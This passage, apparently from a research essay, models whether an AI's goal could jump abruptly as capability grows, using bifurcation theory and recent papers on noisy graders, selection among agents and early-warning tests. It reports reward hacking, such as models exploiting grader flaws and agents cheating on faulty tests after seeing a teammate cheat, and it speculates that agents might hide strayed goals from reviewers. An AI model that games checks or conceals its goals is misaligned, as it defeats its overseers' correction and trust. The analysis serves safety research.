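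The basin of the intended goal also narrows before the threshold. The effective goal can stray by up to 0.53 and still return at m = −0.2, by up to 0.34 at m = −0.1, and by only 0.10 at m = −0.01. The agent would therefore recover from a disturbance of 0.2 at m = −0.1, but the same disturbance at m = −0.01 would send it to the distant attractor while the intended goal is still stable.

### What decides the shape

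The crucial difference between the equations is the sign of the cubic term, which has almost no effect near the intended goal. At m = −0.1, a goal with an error of 0.05 moves back toward the intended goal at a rate of 0.0049 if the term is positive and 0.0051 if it is negative. At an error of 0.4, the goal in the jump case moves away from the intended goal, whereas with −x³ in place of the last two terms it would return quickly.

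Whether a jump is possible depends on the sign of the cubic term, and a modeler can only get that sign from some account of how the restoring force works. Suppose human reviewers supply the force, with a strength of 1 when errors are small. Large errors may be easier to notice, in which case the strength might grow with the goal's distance x from where it started, as 1 + x², and the cubic term would be negative. But an agent whose goal has strayed further may have more reason to hide it, in which case the strength might shrink as 1 − x² and the cubic term would be positive. When the goal has strayed by 0.5, the reviewers' correction has a strength of 1.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

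The arguments for the sharp left turn do not supply these terms. Soares's incentive to avoid shutdown is a reason to expect the pressure to grow, and Christiano's corrigible agent is a reason to expect the restoring force to grow, but both concern m. The story in which OpenMind's system deceives its operators comes closest, since it suggests that correction gets harder as the goal strays. It still leaves open how fast correction weakens and what eventually stops the goal from moving.

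The constant push also affects when and whether the goal jumps. Adding a push of just 0.01 to the jump case moves the jump from m = 0 to m = −0.087, which lowers the threshold from c = 20 to about c = 7. The goal is only 0.17 from the intended one just before it jumps to 0.96. A larger push makes the jump smaller, and a push of more than about 0.13 removes it, because the goal has already drifted so far that no gap is left. So even knowing the sign of the cubic term would not be enough to tell whether the goal jumps.

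The smooth equation can also produce a jump if something other than m changes. Suppose an agent at m = 1 has its goal at 1.05, and developers gradually apply a steady push in the opposite direction. The goal moves back to 0.58, but when the net push reaches −0.385, that attractor disappears and the goal jumps past the intended one at zero to −1.15. The developers cannot hold it at zero because zero is unstable. Mathematicians call this a cusp, after the shape of the region with two attractors on a plot of m against the push. An American Mathematical Society column gives the formula for the edge of that region. In the notation used here, there are two attractors whenever the push in either direction is smaller than 0.385 times m^1.5.

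### The charge that the modeler put the jump there

The modeler chose all the signs and sizes that separate the jump case from the smooth one. A critic can therefore object that the bifurcation framing assumes what it is supposed to explain. Somebody who expects a sharp left turn can write an equation that produces one and then present the turn as a result of the mathematics. The model is also hard to refute. If a more capable agent turns out to be aligned, the modeler can say the threshold is higher than expected, and if alignment gets worse gradually, the modeler can switch to the smooth equation.

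Scientists have had this argument before, about catastrophe theory. According to Jeffrey (2023), the French mathematician René Thom introduced the theory to explain how smooth changes in a system's equations can produce discontinuities in its behavior. In the 1970s the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman made it famous by applying it to subjects including stock market crashes, wars and prison riots. Its two main tools were the cusp and the fold, which is another name for the tangent bifurcation that made the left-leaning rod swing to the right.

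Zeeman's model of prison riots was one of the weakest applications of catastrophe theory. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, describes how Zeeman fitted a cusp with two parameters, alienation and tension, to 1972 records from Gartree Prison. He measured alienation as the sum of punishments and segregation, and tension as the sum of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Critics objected that the variables were arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser thinks the critics were mostly right.

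The mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such models in *Nature* in 1977. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used a model of war as their main example. They argued that the model's catastrophes, which were supposed to explain real behavior, were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". They also found the hypotheses of many such models ambiguous or far-fetched and thought simpler mathematics would do better.

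Their objection is even stronger against a bifurcation model of the sharp left turn. Wars and riots break out suddenly, so Zeeman was at least restating something people had seen. Nobody has seen an AI system's goal jump as its capability passed a threshold, so anyone who builds that jump into a model would only be restating an expectation.

Catastrophe theorists replied to their critics. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, cites a series of letters in *Nature* that listed errors and misquotations in the critics' article. He adds that the critics attacked a model of denaturation, in which large biological molecules lose their shape, without knowing that two later papers had already dealt with their legitimate objections. Rosser also thinks the critics overreached. For example, they argued that some surface can be fitted to any set of points, so a good fit in one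 region never confirms the overall shape. That argument would also rule out nearly all statistical work with curved relationships.

Zeeman's stock market model held up better than his prison model. It has two kinds of traders. Fundamentalists know what a share is worth and buy when it is cheap, while chartists buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling. A market of fundamentalists is stable, but when there are enough chartists, prices can jump. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because its chartists did not have the rational expectations that economists then commonly assumed. The Dow Jones index later fell by 22 percent in a single day, October 19, 1987. Models in which some traders follow trends are now common, and Rosser concludes that later work has supported Zeeman's main insight.

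But the critics were partly right. Thom himself eventually agreed that their main complaint, that the models were inadequate in practice, was essentially well founded, and he defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying situations. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, also concedes that its practical results are limited and defends it on philosophical grounds. According to Jeffrey, the theory has since been largely absorbed into the wider study of bifurcations, and its importance to science was never really in doubt.

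Models of sudden jumps differ in whether they have a mechanism behind the jump. Even Zahler and Sussmann accepted that the theory might work in fields like structural mechanics, where the equations come from physical laws, as they do for the buckling rod. In the stock market model, the chartists provide a reason why a price change should feed on itself. Ecologists used a fold to study how to catch as many Great Lakes trout as possible without causing a collapse, and their nonlinear terms came from the interaction of predators and prey. The prison model had no comparable explanation for why its surface should fold. So far, the jump equation for an AI's goal most resembles the prison model, because the story about reviewers and hiding is a guess about a mechanism that nobody has measured.

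### How far the mathematics can answer

The best reply to the charge is that an outcome can jump without a jump in the factors that produce it, as a commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* pointed out. The commenter thinks this almost certainly applies to the settings that control how a model learns and to which basin a learning process ends up in, and probably to capacities such as self-awareness and self-improvement.

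The jump equation shows how this is possible. Two agents start with an error of 0.01, one with m at −0.01 and the other with m at 0.01. After 50 units of time their errors are still close, at about 0.006 and 0.017. After 300 units they are 0.0005 and 1.00. The error at any fixed time depends smoothly on m, and only where the goal finally settles changes abruptly. The second agent stays close to the intended goal for most of those 300 units. It takes about 196 units to reach an error of 0.1, and then only 36 more to reach 0.9.

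This refutes one version of the objection, that anybody who believes AI develops continuously must reject a sudden change of goal. But it shows only that such a change is possible, because the smooth equation is just as continuous and in it the goal never jumps as m rises. The commenter's more specific claims about learning may well be true, but they need evidence from actual learning processes. Even if they are true, a learning process could have many basins without the aligned one ever losing its stability.

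Catastrophe theory offers a stronger reply, because its mathematics limits the shapes available to a modeler. The encyclopedia entry *Catastrophe Theory* explains that with one or two external factors and no special symmetry, folds and cusps are the only forms that survive small changes to the equations. Any other form breaks up into folds and cusps, much as three lines that cross at a single point will cross at three separate points if one of them is moved slightly. This is true however many variables the system has.

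The jump equation responds equally to positive and negative errors. This symmetry was convenient but unrealistic, because there is no reason why an AI's goal should do the same. When we added a constant push of 0.01, the symmetry disappeared, and the goal's attractor was lost in a fold bifurcation. A modeler can therefore argue that the goal will probably jump if rising capability destroys the aligned attractor, whatever the details.

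That is a real gain over simply choosing an equation with a jump in it, but the theorem helps only if the attractor disappears, and in the smooth case it never does. The theorem also applies only to systems that always move downhill on some fixed landscape, as a ball does on a hillside. An equation for a single variable always has such a landscape, but one for a goal that can stray in several directions may not. Critics of catastrophe theory raised this difficulty too, and Rosser considers it a serious problem for many applications in economics. The Hopf bifurcation, one of the elementary bifurcations Schöner lists, needs no landscape. In it, a resting state gives way to a repeating cycle, and in his standard example the size of the cycle grows from zero as the square root of the parameter. If an agent's goal behaved this way, it would begin to circle the intended goal at a small distance,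 without jumping.

The objection that the jump was built into the equation doesn't refute the claim that a jump could happen, but it does undercut the claim that the model gives us a reason to expect one. To answer it fully, a modeler would have to derive the nonlinear terms from how a system learns, or measure them by shifting goals far from where they started and recording which ones return.

### What the framing adds

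The framing is still useful without a demonstrated jump, because writing down an equation exposes assumptions that the verbal arguments leave vague.

1. It separates a jump in alignment from a jump in capability. In the jump case, m rises smoothly and only the goal jumps. Steady progress on benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a goal will change gradually. In the other direction, a leap in capability could take a goal far along the smooth curve without any loss of stability.

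2. It says when a failure would be hard to reverse. In the smooth case, developers who reduce m see the goal retrace its path, so they can proceed until something looks wrong and then back off. In the jump case, the same plan fails unless they go back a long way or kept a copy from before the failure. Anyone who proposes to scale back at the first sign of trouble is assuming that there is little or no hysteresis.

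3. It forces the modeler to name a restoring force. If there is none, as in Soares's free-parameter picture, m can never be negative, and the word "bifurcation" would be a mistake.

4. It turns part of the disagreement about the sharp left turn into a narrower question, whether correction gets stronger or weaker as a goal strays further. People who will never agree about apes and condoms could still agree on an experiment to find out.

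## Deriving the threshold from a training process: two published models

The jump equation has a threshold because a modeler chose terms that produce one. Two papers from 2026 instead derive a threshold from a rule for how training or selection works. One models how often a language model gives wrong answers as it trains with an unreliable grader, and the other models the average goal of a population of agents.

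### From a grader to an equation

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes group-normalized reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. To calculate an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

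In a group of eight with four passes, each pass has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. With only two passes, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Graders make two kinds of mistake. Tests for code may miss a bug, or they may reject a correct program because its output has an unexpected format. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that a good answer passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that a bad one does. Their difference,

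J = TPR − FPR

is what statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flips a coin. It is negative only if bad answers pass more often than good ones.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt badly. Good answers earn TPR on average and bad ones earn J less, so the average reward is q = TPR − Jp. Good answers therefore beat this average by Jp, and bad ones fall short of it by J(1 − p). The advantage is the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation of the reward, σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), so the advantage of a good answer is J/σ(p) higher than that of a bad one.

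Training acts on this gap through the model's internal score for bad answers, z, which determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two factors of p(1 − p) enter along the way. One comes from sampling, because a group in which nearly all the answers are of one kind offers little to compare. The other comes from the score, because a change in z hardly moves p when p is near 0 or 1. With a learning rate of η, and with time measured in training steps, the result is

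dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p² (1 − p)²

This describes the average effect of many small steps. It assumes the grader's mistakes are random, so every bad answer has the same chance of passing. Rad and colleagues also work out the case with many kinds of good and bad answers, which adds a positive factor that changes the speed but not the direction.

### The exchange of stability

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether p rises or falls. The fixed points are p = 0, where all answers are good, and p = 1, where all are bad. If J is positive, p = 0 is an attractor and p = 1 is unstable. If J is negative, the reverse holds. At J = 0, every value of p is an equilibrium, so p is a neutral direction.

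The stable share of bad answers therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as J falls through zero, although the jump is not built into the equation. There is no hysteresis, because the direction in which the share changes reverses at J = 0 whether J is falling or rising.

The approach to p = 0 differs from the rod's return to the vertical. The rod loses the same fraction of its tilt in each unit of time. For a small share of bad answers, the equation becomes dp/dt = −(ηJ/σ₀)p², where σ₀ = √(TPR(1 − TPR)), so a share ten times smaller shrinks a hundred times more slowly. The eigenvalue at p = 0 is zero for every J, and the share dies away as

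p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt)

instead of exponentially. (If the grader never rejects a good answer, σ₀ is zero and the share falls faster, as 1/t².) Recovery still takes longer as J falls, in proportion to 1/J, but a tester who wanted to see this would have to compare disturbances of the same size.

### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using about 10,000 Python problems for training and another 594 for validation. They checked each answer with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to get the error rates they wanted. They trained for 1,410 steps and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on its first attempt.

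| J | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8 percent |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0 percent |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6 percent |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 percent |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 percent |

As the equation predicts, the model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The equation predicts the speeds less well. At the model's starting accuracy, it predicts that the model should get worse at J = −0.1 about an eighth as fast as it improves in the better of the two runs at J = 0.3. Instead, the model lost nearly all its accuracy in the time that run took to gain three points. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers, which run into the length limit and fail automatically. That would add false negatives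 and lower J further.

The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, and Rad and colleagues connect this to late-time decay rates. But by those rates, the model whose grader never rejects a good answer should have done better, and it did worse. The full equation explains the difference better. When most answers are bad, a lenient grader gives a noisy mixture of passes and fails, while a strict one gives a few passes that stand out. At an accuracy of 12.8 percent, J/σ(p) is more than twice as large for the strict grader.

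The paper claims that, as long as J stays positive, noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports exceptions to the rule in both directions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a different algorithm, collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30 percent of questions, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, although the rule predicts no learning when J is zero, as it was with the random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems.

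### Adding capability

The equation does not include capability, and the experiment used one model throughout. To connect the equation to the sharp left turn, a modeler has to specify how J depends on c. The link below is an assumption that Rad and colleagues do not make.

Suppose developers keep the same grader while their models improve, and the models' wrong answers become more convincing. Good answers pass 70 percent of the time at every level of capability, while the false-positive rate is 0.1 + 0.2c. Then J = 0.6 − 0.2c, which reaches zero at c = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the late-time formula gives the number of steps that training needs to bring the share of bad answers down to 1 percent:

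| c | False-positive rate | J | Steps to reach p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 760 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2,300 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | never |

(From an even split between good and bad answers, the full equation takes slightly longer, about 840 steps at c = 0 and 5,000 at c = 2.5.)

This is a complete bifurcation model, with a state, a parameter, a restoring force and a derived threshold. Training takes longer and longer as c approaches 3, which provides a warning, but the failure could be easy to miss. At c = 3.5, a model that starts with 1 percent bad answers takes about 2,400 steps to reach 2 percent and about 4,900 to reach half. Reversing the failure is also slow, even though there is no hysteresis. If developers returned to c = 2.5 after the share of bad answers had reached 99 percent, they would need about 10,300 steps to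 bring it back to 1 percent.

The jump also depends on how developers train. They often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Rad and colleagues show that any such penalty, however weak, replaces the exchange of stability with a single equilibrium between 0 and 1, which moves smoothly as J changes. If the reference model gives bad answers half the time and the penalty's strength is a tenth of the learning rate, the share of bad answers settles at 0.16 for c = 0, 0.38 for c = 2.5, 0.50 for c = 3 and 0.63 for c = 3.5. Developers using the same grader and the same models could therefore see either a jump or a gradual decline, depending on whether they add the penalty.

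### How strong the condition is

J is negative only if the grader accepts bad answers more often than good ones. A very poor grader, one that accepts 60 percent of bad answers and 70 percent of good ones, still moves training in the right direction.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a grader with natural flaws instead of artificial ones. One group of small coding models trained on a standard problem set with its original tests, about three per problem, and another trained on the same problems with about a hundred extra tests for each. The original tests rewarded a good deal of wrong code, and close to half of the rewarded programs that would have failed the extra tests had real bugs. Both groups still improved, and after 400 steps the group with the original tests was only 0.20 percentage points behind on new problems. The share of wrongly rewarded answers did not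 grow during training, so these models seem to have kept making their existing mistakes instead of learning to exploit the tests.

Some evidence suggests that false positives increase with capability, as the added link assumes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. A given judge was much worse at detecting stronger models' errors, but accepted their correct answers only slightly more often. Gupta and Joshi cite one judge from this study that caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the model it judged got stronger. The share fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If it accepted 90 percent of correct answers throughout, J would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07, which is close to the threshold but still on the safe side.

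On hard problems, J might be lower. The survey also reports that correct answers failed 49 percent of the time on the hardest quarter of the problems, against 0.6 percent on the easiest. If a judge accepted only 51 percent of correct answers and 83 percent of wrong ones, J would be −0.32. This value is calculated from two separate figures, not measured, and neither figure comes from a model in training. But the equation applies to one prompt at a time, so a model could get worse on its hardest prompts while its average accuracy rose.

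### When a model can learn which errors pass

Random grading errors are the mildest kind. If a grader always accepts a particular wrong answer, a model can learn to give that answer. The false-positive rate then depends on the model's behavior, so J no longer stays constant as p changes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer, so J can never be negative. Wrong answers either always pass, in which case they are called hacks, or always fail. For example, a model could start with 20 percent correct answers, 5 percent hacks and 75 percent rejected answers, and end with 15 percent correct answers, 60 percent hacks and 25 percent rejected answers. Its average reward would triple from 0.25 to 0.75, even though it gave fewer correct answers. J would fall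 from 0.94 to 0.29 without reaching zero.

Moya and colleagues derive the condition for this to happen. The share of correct answers tends to rise as more answers pass, but it tends to fall as hacks displace correct answers among those that pass. Correctness declines whenever the second effect is larger. They also find a feedback loop in which hacks get more weight in the training signal as they become more common, which favors further hacking. A jump needs this kind of self-reinforcement. However, the result holds only for the model's current state, and other effects can reverse the growth, so it does not establish a second attractor.

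Real training can fail in this way even when hacks are very rare at first. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers made the grader accept any answer that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean grader. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A model that never produces such a trigger won't start hacking, however large the reward, but a more capable successor might find the hack. Greater capability could then cause the failure even if the grader got no worse on the answers it already grades.

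So J = 0 is the threshold for the least harmful kind of error. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the theory is that it has no similar equation for exploitable errors under group-normalized training.

J is also hard to measure. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the training record, including the rewards, the answers and the model's own probabilities, whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all right. Developers need an independent check on at least some of the answers.

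### Answers are not goals

Even with a perfect measurement of J, p would describe a model's answers, not its goal. A model that always tries to pass the grader gives whichever kind of answer, good or bad, passes more often. This objective fits its behavior on both sides of J = 0, so the exchange of stability could be reward hacking under a fixed objective. The earlier learning rule for complying and defecting had the same limitation, but this equation comes from an algorithm that developers use.

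### A population under control and selection

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) gives an equation for goals themselves. The paper defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress toward its goal, and it models its theory of value on information theory. One part concerns a population of agents that compete for resources. Each agent has a share of the resources and a goal, represented as a point in a space of possible goals. The mean goal is the average of the agents' goals, weighted by their resource shares.

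Two forces move the mean: control and selection. Control comes from whoever oversees the agents, who pulls every goal toward a target at a rate of γ, the control gain, times the goal's distance from the target. Selection gives a larger share to agents whose goals bring in more resources, so the mean moves toward their goals even if no agent changes its own.

The biologist George Price worked out the size of the selection effect in 1970. Take two agents with equal shares, one with its goal 1 unit below the target and the other 1 unit above. If the first agent's resources shrink by 10 percent per unit of time and the second's grow by 10 percent, the mean moves up at a rate of 0.1. In general the rate is Vg, where V is the dispersion (the variance of the goals) and g is the selection pull, meaning how much faster an agent's resources grow for each unit that its goal lies further out. Here V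 is 1 and g is 0.1. If x is the distance of the mean goal from the target, then

dx/dt = −γx + Vg

and the population settles at x = Vg/γ, which Qian calls the residual misalignment. It is zero only if the agents all have the same goal or if straying from the target doesn't pay.

Qian acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. An automatic control system that tracks a steadily moving target lags behind it by a constant distance for the same reason. But the equation gives a precise form to an idea close to Soares's free parameter, because in this theory only control and selection can move a goal.

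If the selection pull Vg is the same everywhere, any positive control gain γ keeps the population stable. A threshold appears only if the pull gets stronger as the mean goal strays. The equilibrium is then stable if γ exceeds the rate at which Vg increases with x. With goals in several dimensions, γ must exceed the largest real part of the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of Vg.

For a one-dimensional example, let the dispersion be 0.5 and the selection pull 0.2 + x. Then

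dx/dt = −(γ − 0.5)x + 0.1

and the residual misalignment is 0.1/(γ − 0.5). It is 0.2 at a control gain of 1 and 1.0 at a gain of 0.6, and it grows without limit as the gain falls to 0.5. Below that there is no stable equilibrium. At a gain of 0.4, a population that starts exactly on target is 1.7 away after 10 units of time and 19 away after 30.

Unlike the aligned goal in the jump equation, the aligned goal in this model visibly drifts before it loses stability. But the equation is linear, so nothing in it stops a goal that has started to run away. It gives the threshold but not where the goal ends up, and it again leaves open whether the goal jumps or departs smoothly.

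This model does not include capability either, so linking γ to capability c requires an added assumption, as it did for J. If more capable agents are harder to control, so that γ = 1.5/c, the residual is 0.2 at c = 1.5 and 1.0 at c = 2.5, and the threshold is at c = 3.

Qian concludes that developers should fix incentives before they spend on oversight, because removing the selection pull removes the residual misalignment at any control gain. In the example, the effect depends on which part of the pull they remove. Suppose developers arrange incentives so that there is no pull on a population exactly on target, which changes the pull from 0.2 + x to x. The residual is then zero for any gain above 0.5, but the threshold stays at 0.5, so even the smallest error still grows at a gain of 0.4. To remove the threshold, developers would have to keep the pull from increasing with distance from the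 target.

### Qian's test

Qian tested the formula for the residual on a population of agents all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with criteria fixed in advance. The formula applies only to agents with different goals, so Qian required their goals to have a dispersion of at least 5.31 on the experiment's scale. None of the 72 runs reached this minimum, and the highest value was 4.85. The agents' goals converged until selection had almost nothing to act on. Earlier attempts with smaller models also failed to meet the formula's assumptions, for other reasons.

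The control term may be part of the explanation, because pulling every agent toward the same target also pulls the agents toward one another. On its own, this shrinks the dispersion at a rate of 2γ. With a gain of 1, a dispersion of 0.5 would fall to 0.07 after one unit of time. The formula treats V as nearly constant, so it needs some source of new variation, such as mutation in living things.

According to the formula, the residual should change gradually as incentives and control change. Instead, the populations stayed with one attractor until the settings crossed a boundary, then switched to another. Qian therefore concluded that the scaling law holds only as a theorem about populations that keep their dispersion, and that no language-model population tested so far does so.

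Qian noticed that near the boundary, weakening the incentive to stray brought every run to perfect alignment, while strengthening control had no effect. This exploratory observation supports the advice to start with incentives, but it doesn't support the equation, in which a higher gain always reduces the residual of a stable population.

The steps look more like a sharp turn than anything in the formula does. But the experiment varied incentives and control using a single model, so it provides no evidence about capability. The switch could also be optimum switching by agents that wanted resources all along.

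### Applying the models to a single agent

The sharp left turn concerns the goal of one agent, which neither model represents. Rad and colleagues model one agent without representing its goal, while the goals in Qian's model do not belong to a single agent. In both models, the threshold comes from selection among the members of a mixture, as it does in Mohseni's population of AI variants.

In Qian's equation, a lone agent has a dispersion of zero. Selection then has no variation to act on, and any positive control gain returns the goal to the target, so there is no threshold. The equation could still apply to an agent made of competing parts, like the loose collection of heuristics that some people expect early in training. V would then measure how much the parts disagree, and g would measure how much more reward the deviant parts earn. Nobody has identified such parts in a real network or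 measured how they compete.

The grading equation can be stretched to cover the model's reasons for its answers. An answer then counts as good if the model gives it for the intended reason, and bad if it gives it for another reason, such as pleasing the grader. The grader sees only the text, so if both reasons lead to the same text, both kinds of answer pass equally often and J is exactly zero. Every mixture of reasons is then an equilibrium, so the mixture is Soares's free parameter again. J is positive only while the wrong reasons lead to worse text, and it falls toward zero as capability grows. J would be negative only if the grader preferred answers given for the wrong reason, as a grader who rewards flattery might.

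This version has the right form for a sharp left turn, with a restoring force that weakens as capability grows and a push that can overcome it. But it works only if a model picks its reason separately for each answer, much as it picks the answer itself. To calculate J, a tester would also have to know the reason behind each answer, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows cannot be learned from behavior alone.

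## Testing for a threshold in current AI systems

The bifurcation model makes predictions that developers could check on existing AI systems, even if none of those systems has taken a sharp left turn. Near a threshold, a disturbed goal should be slow to return to its previous state. If the goal can jump, undoing the change that caused the jump should not immediately restore the old goal, and training runs that follow the same recipe should split between two different goals. All of these effects can have other causes, so a careless tester could infer a threshold that doesn't exist.

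### Push and release

A developer can push an AI model by briefly training it on data that favor a slightly different goal. The developer then releases it by resuming ordinary training, and tracks how fast its behavior returns to normal. If the behavior loses 63 percent of its displacement in 100 training steps, the recovery rate is 0.01 per step. The developer repeats this test on increasingly capable models. If the aligned attractor is losing stability, the recovery rate should fall toward zero as capability rises.

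In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment that comes close to this for one level of capability. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

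On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On more realistic chats, the two versions given the documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, such as impossible coding problems that can lead a model to cheat, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

If we treat the documents as a push, two opposite pushes led to nearly the same behavior, as we would expect with a single attractor. But the documents may never have changed the model's behavior on agent tasks, in which case the model didn't return from anything. Even if there is a single attractor, it need not be the aligned one. OpenAI varied the documents and the number of reinforcement learning steps but used only one size of model, so the results don't show how stability depends on capability.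 Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would make it a proper push-and-release test.

Such a test can give misleading results. For example, larger models usually train at lower learning rates, and halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed for any recovery. The developer can check for this by also disturbing a harmless habit, such as a preferred date format, and measuring how long it takes to recover. If both recoveries slow down equally, the cause is probably the training method.

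The push may also go in the wrong direction. An agent could recover quickly from every push its developers think of while it is about to lose stability in another direction.

A model's behavior can recover before the internal changes behind it have fully reversed. When Beigi and colleagues switched a coding model to honest tests, it soon stopped cheating, but it later relapsed far faster than it had first learned to cheat. A good experiment would therefore push the model a second time and check whether it strays faster than it did the first time.

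Even accurate measurements can lead to a bad forecast. Suppose again that the restoring force is 1/c, and compare an agent with no pressure on its goal with one under a constant pressure of 0.05:

| c | Recovery rate, no pressure | Recovery rate, pressure of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0 |

A straight line through the readings at c = 3 and c = 4 predicts a threshold at c = 7 for the first agent, which has no threshold, and at c = 6.4 for the second, whose threshold is at c = 20. Engineers can extrapolate for a column because they know from mechanics which quantity falls in a straight line, but nobody knows which quantity would do so for an AI's goal.

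### Warning signs without a push

Random disturbances push a goal all the time, so a developer could also watch how it fluctuates. With disturbances of strength D = 0.01, the formula for the spread gives the following values once the goal has settled:

| Recovery rate | Spread | Correlation between readings one unit of time apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

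As recovery slows, the spread of the goal readings grows, and successive readings become more strongly correlated. Carpenter and Brock (2006), in *Rising variance*, proposed growing spread as a leading indicator of ecological transitions. A developer should watch the correlation too, because stronger disturbances also increase the spread. If D quadruples, the spread doubles, but the correlation stays the same.

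These signs give no warning of a failure caused by something other than a weakening attractor. During the last ice age, Greenland's climate repeatedly warmed within decades. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: early warning and wishful thinking*, found no slowing of recovery before these events in an ice-core record. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably pushed the climate from one stable state to another. The failure that Lucassen and colleagues describe in planning agents would also come without slowing. Slowing can be a false alarm too, because in the smooth case recovery slows for a while even though the attractor never loses stability.

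When disturbances are strong enough, a system with two attractors may switch back and forth between them before settling in the new one. Researchers call this flickering, and *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) uses deep learning to detect it. In AI training, flickering might show up as a model that seems aligned at one checkpoint, misaligned at the next and aligned again later.

Machine learning can also search for warning signs that nobody has specified. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) describes a neural network trained on simulations of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, to tell whether a transition was about to happen. A developer could train a similar detector on simulated goals, but it would learn only the kind of transition built into the simulation. The developer also couldn't measure how often the detector misses a jump in the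 goals of real AI systems, because no such jumps have been recorded.

### Reversing the change

A developer can test for hysteresis by raising capability (c) until the aligned behavior fails, then lowering it and recording where the behavior returns. Lowering capability alone is difficult. The developer could limit how long the model reasons, take away its tools, or train a smaller model on its outputs, but each of these changes more than c. Restoring an old copy of the model doesn't test for hysteresis because it also restores the old goal.

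A slow response can look like hysteresis. Suppose a goal smoothly follows capability at a recovery rate of 0.1 per step, while the developer changes capability by 0.01 per step. The goal lags by 0.1 on the way up and on the way down, so the two curves are 0.2 apart. Halving the developer's speed halves this gap to 0.1. In the jump equation, however, the goal leaves at m = 0 and returns at m = −0.25 no matter how slowly the developer changes capability. The test therefore has to include more than one speed to distinguish hysteresis from lag.

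In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied AI agents' exposure to teammates' behavior rather than their capability. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. Of the gpt-5.6-luna agents, 7 percent cheated when working alone, and about 44 percent did when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the team's shared record also showed one accepted cheat by a teammate, 96 percent cheated. For an older model, gpt-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent.

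Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. This looks like hysteresis, although the agents were still in the same conversation and could still read the earlier cheat, so their exposure had not really returned to zero. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. The lasting change seems to have been mostly in the conversation, since the models' weights never changed.

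The absence of hysteresis doesn't rule out a bifurcation either. In the grading equation of Rad and colleagues, the stable outcome switches at the same value of J whether J is rising or falling.

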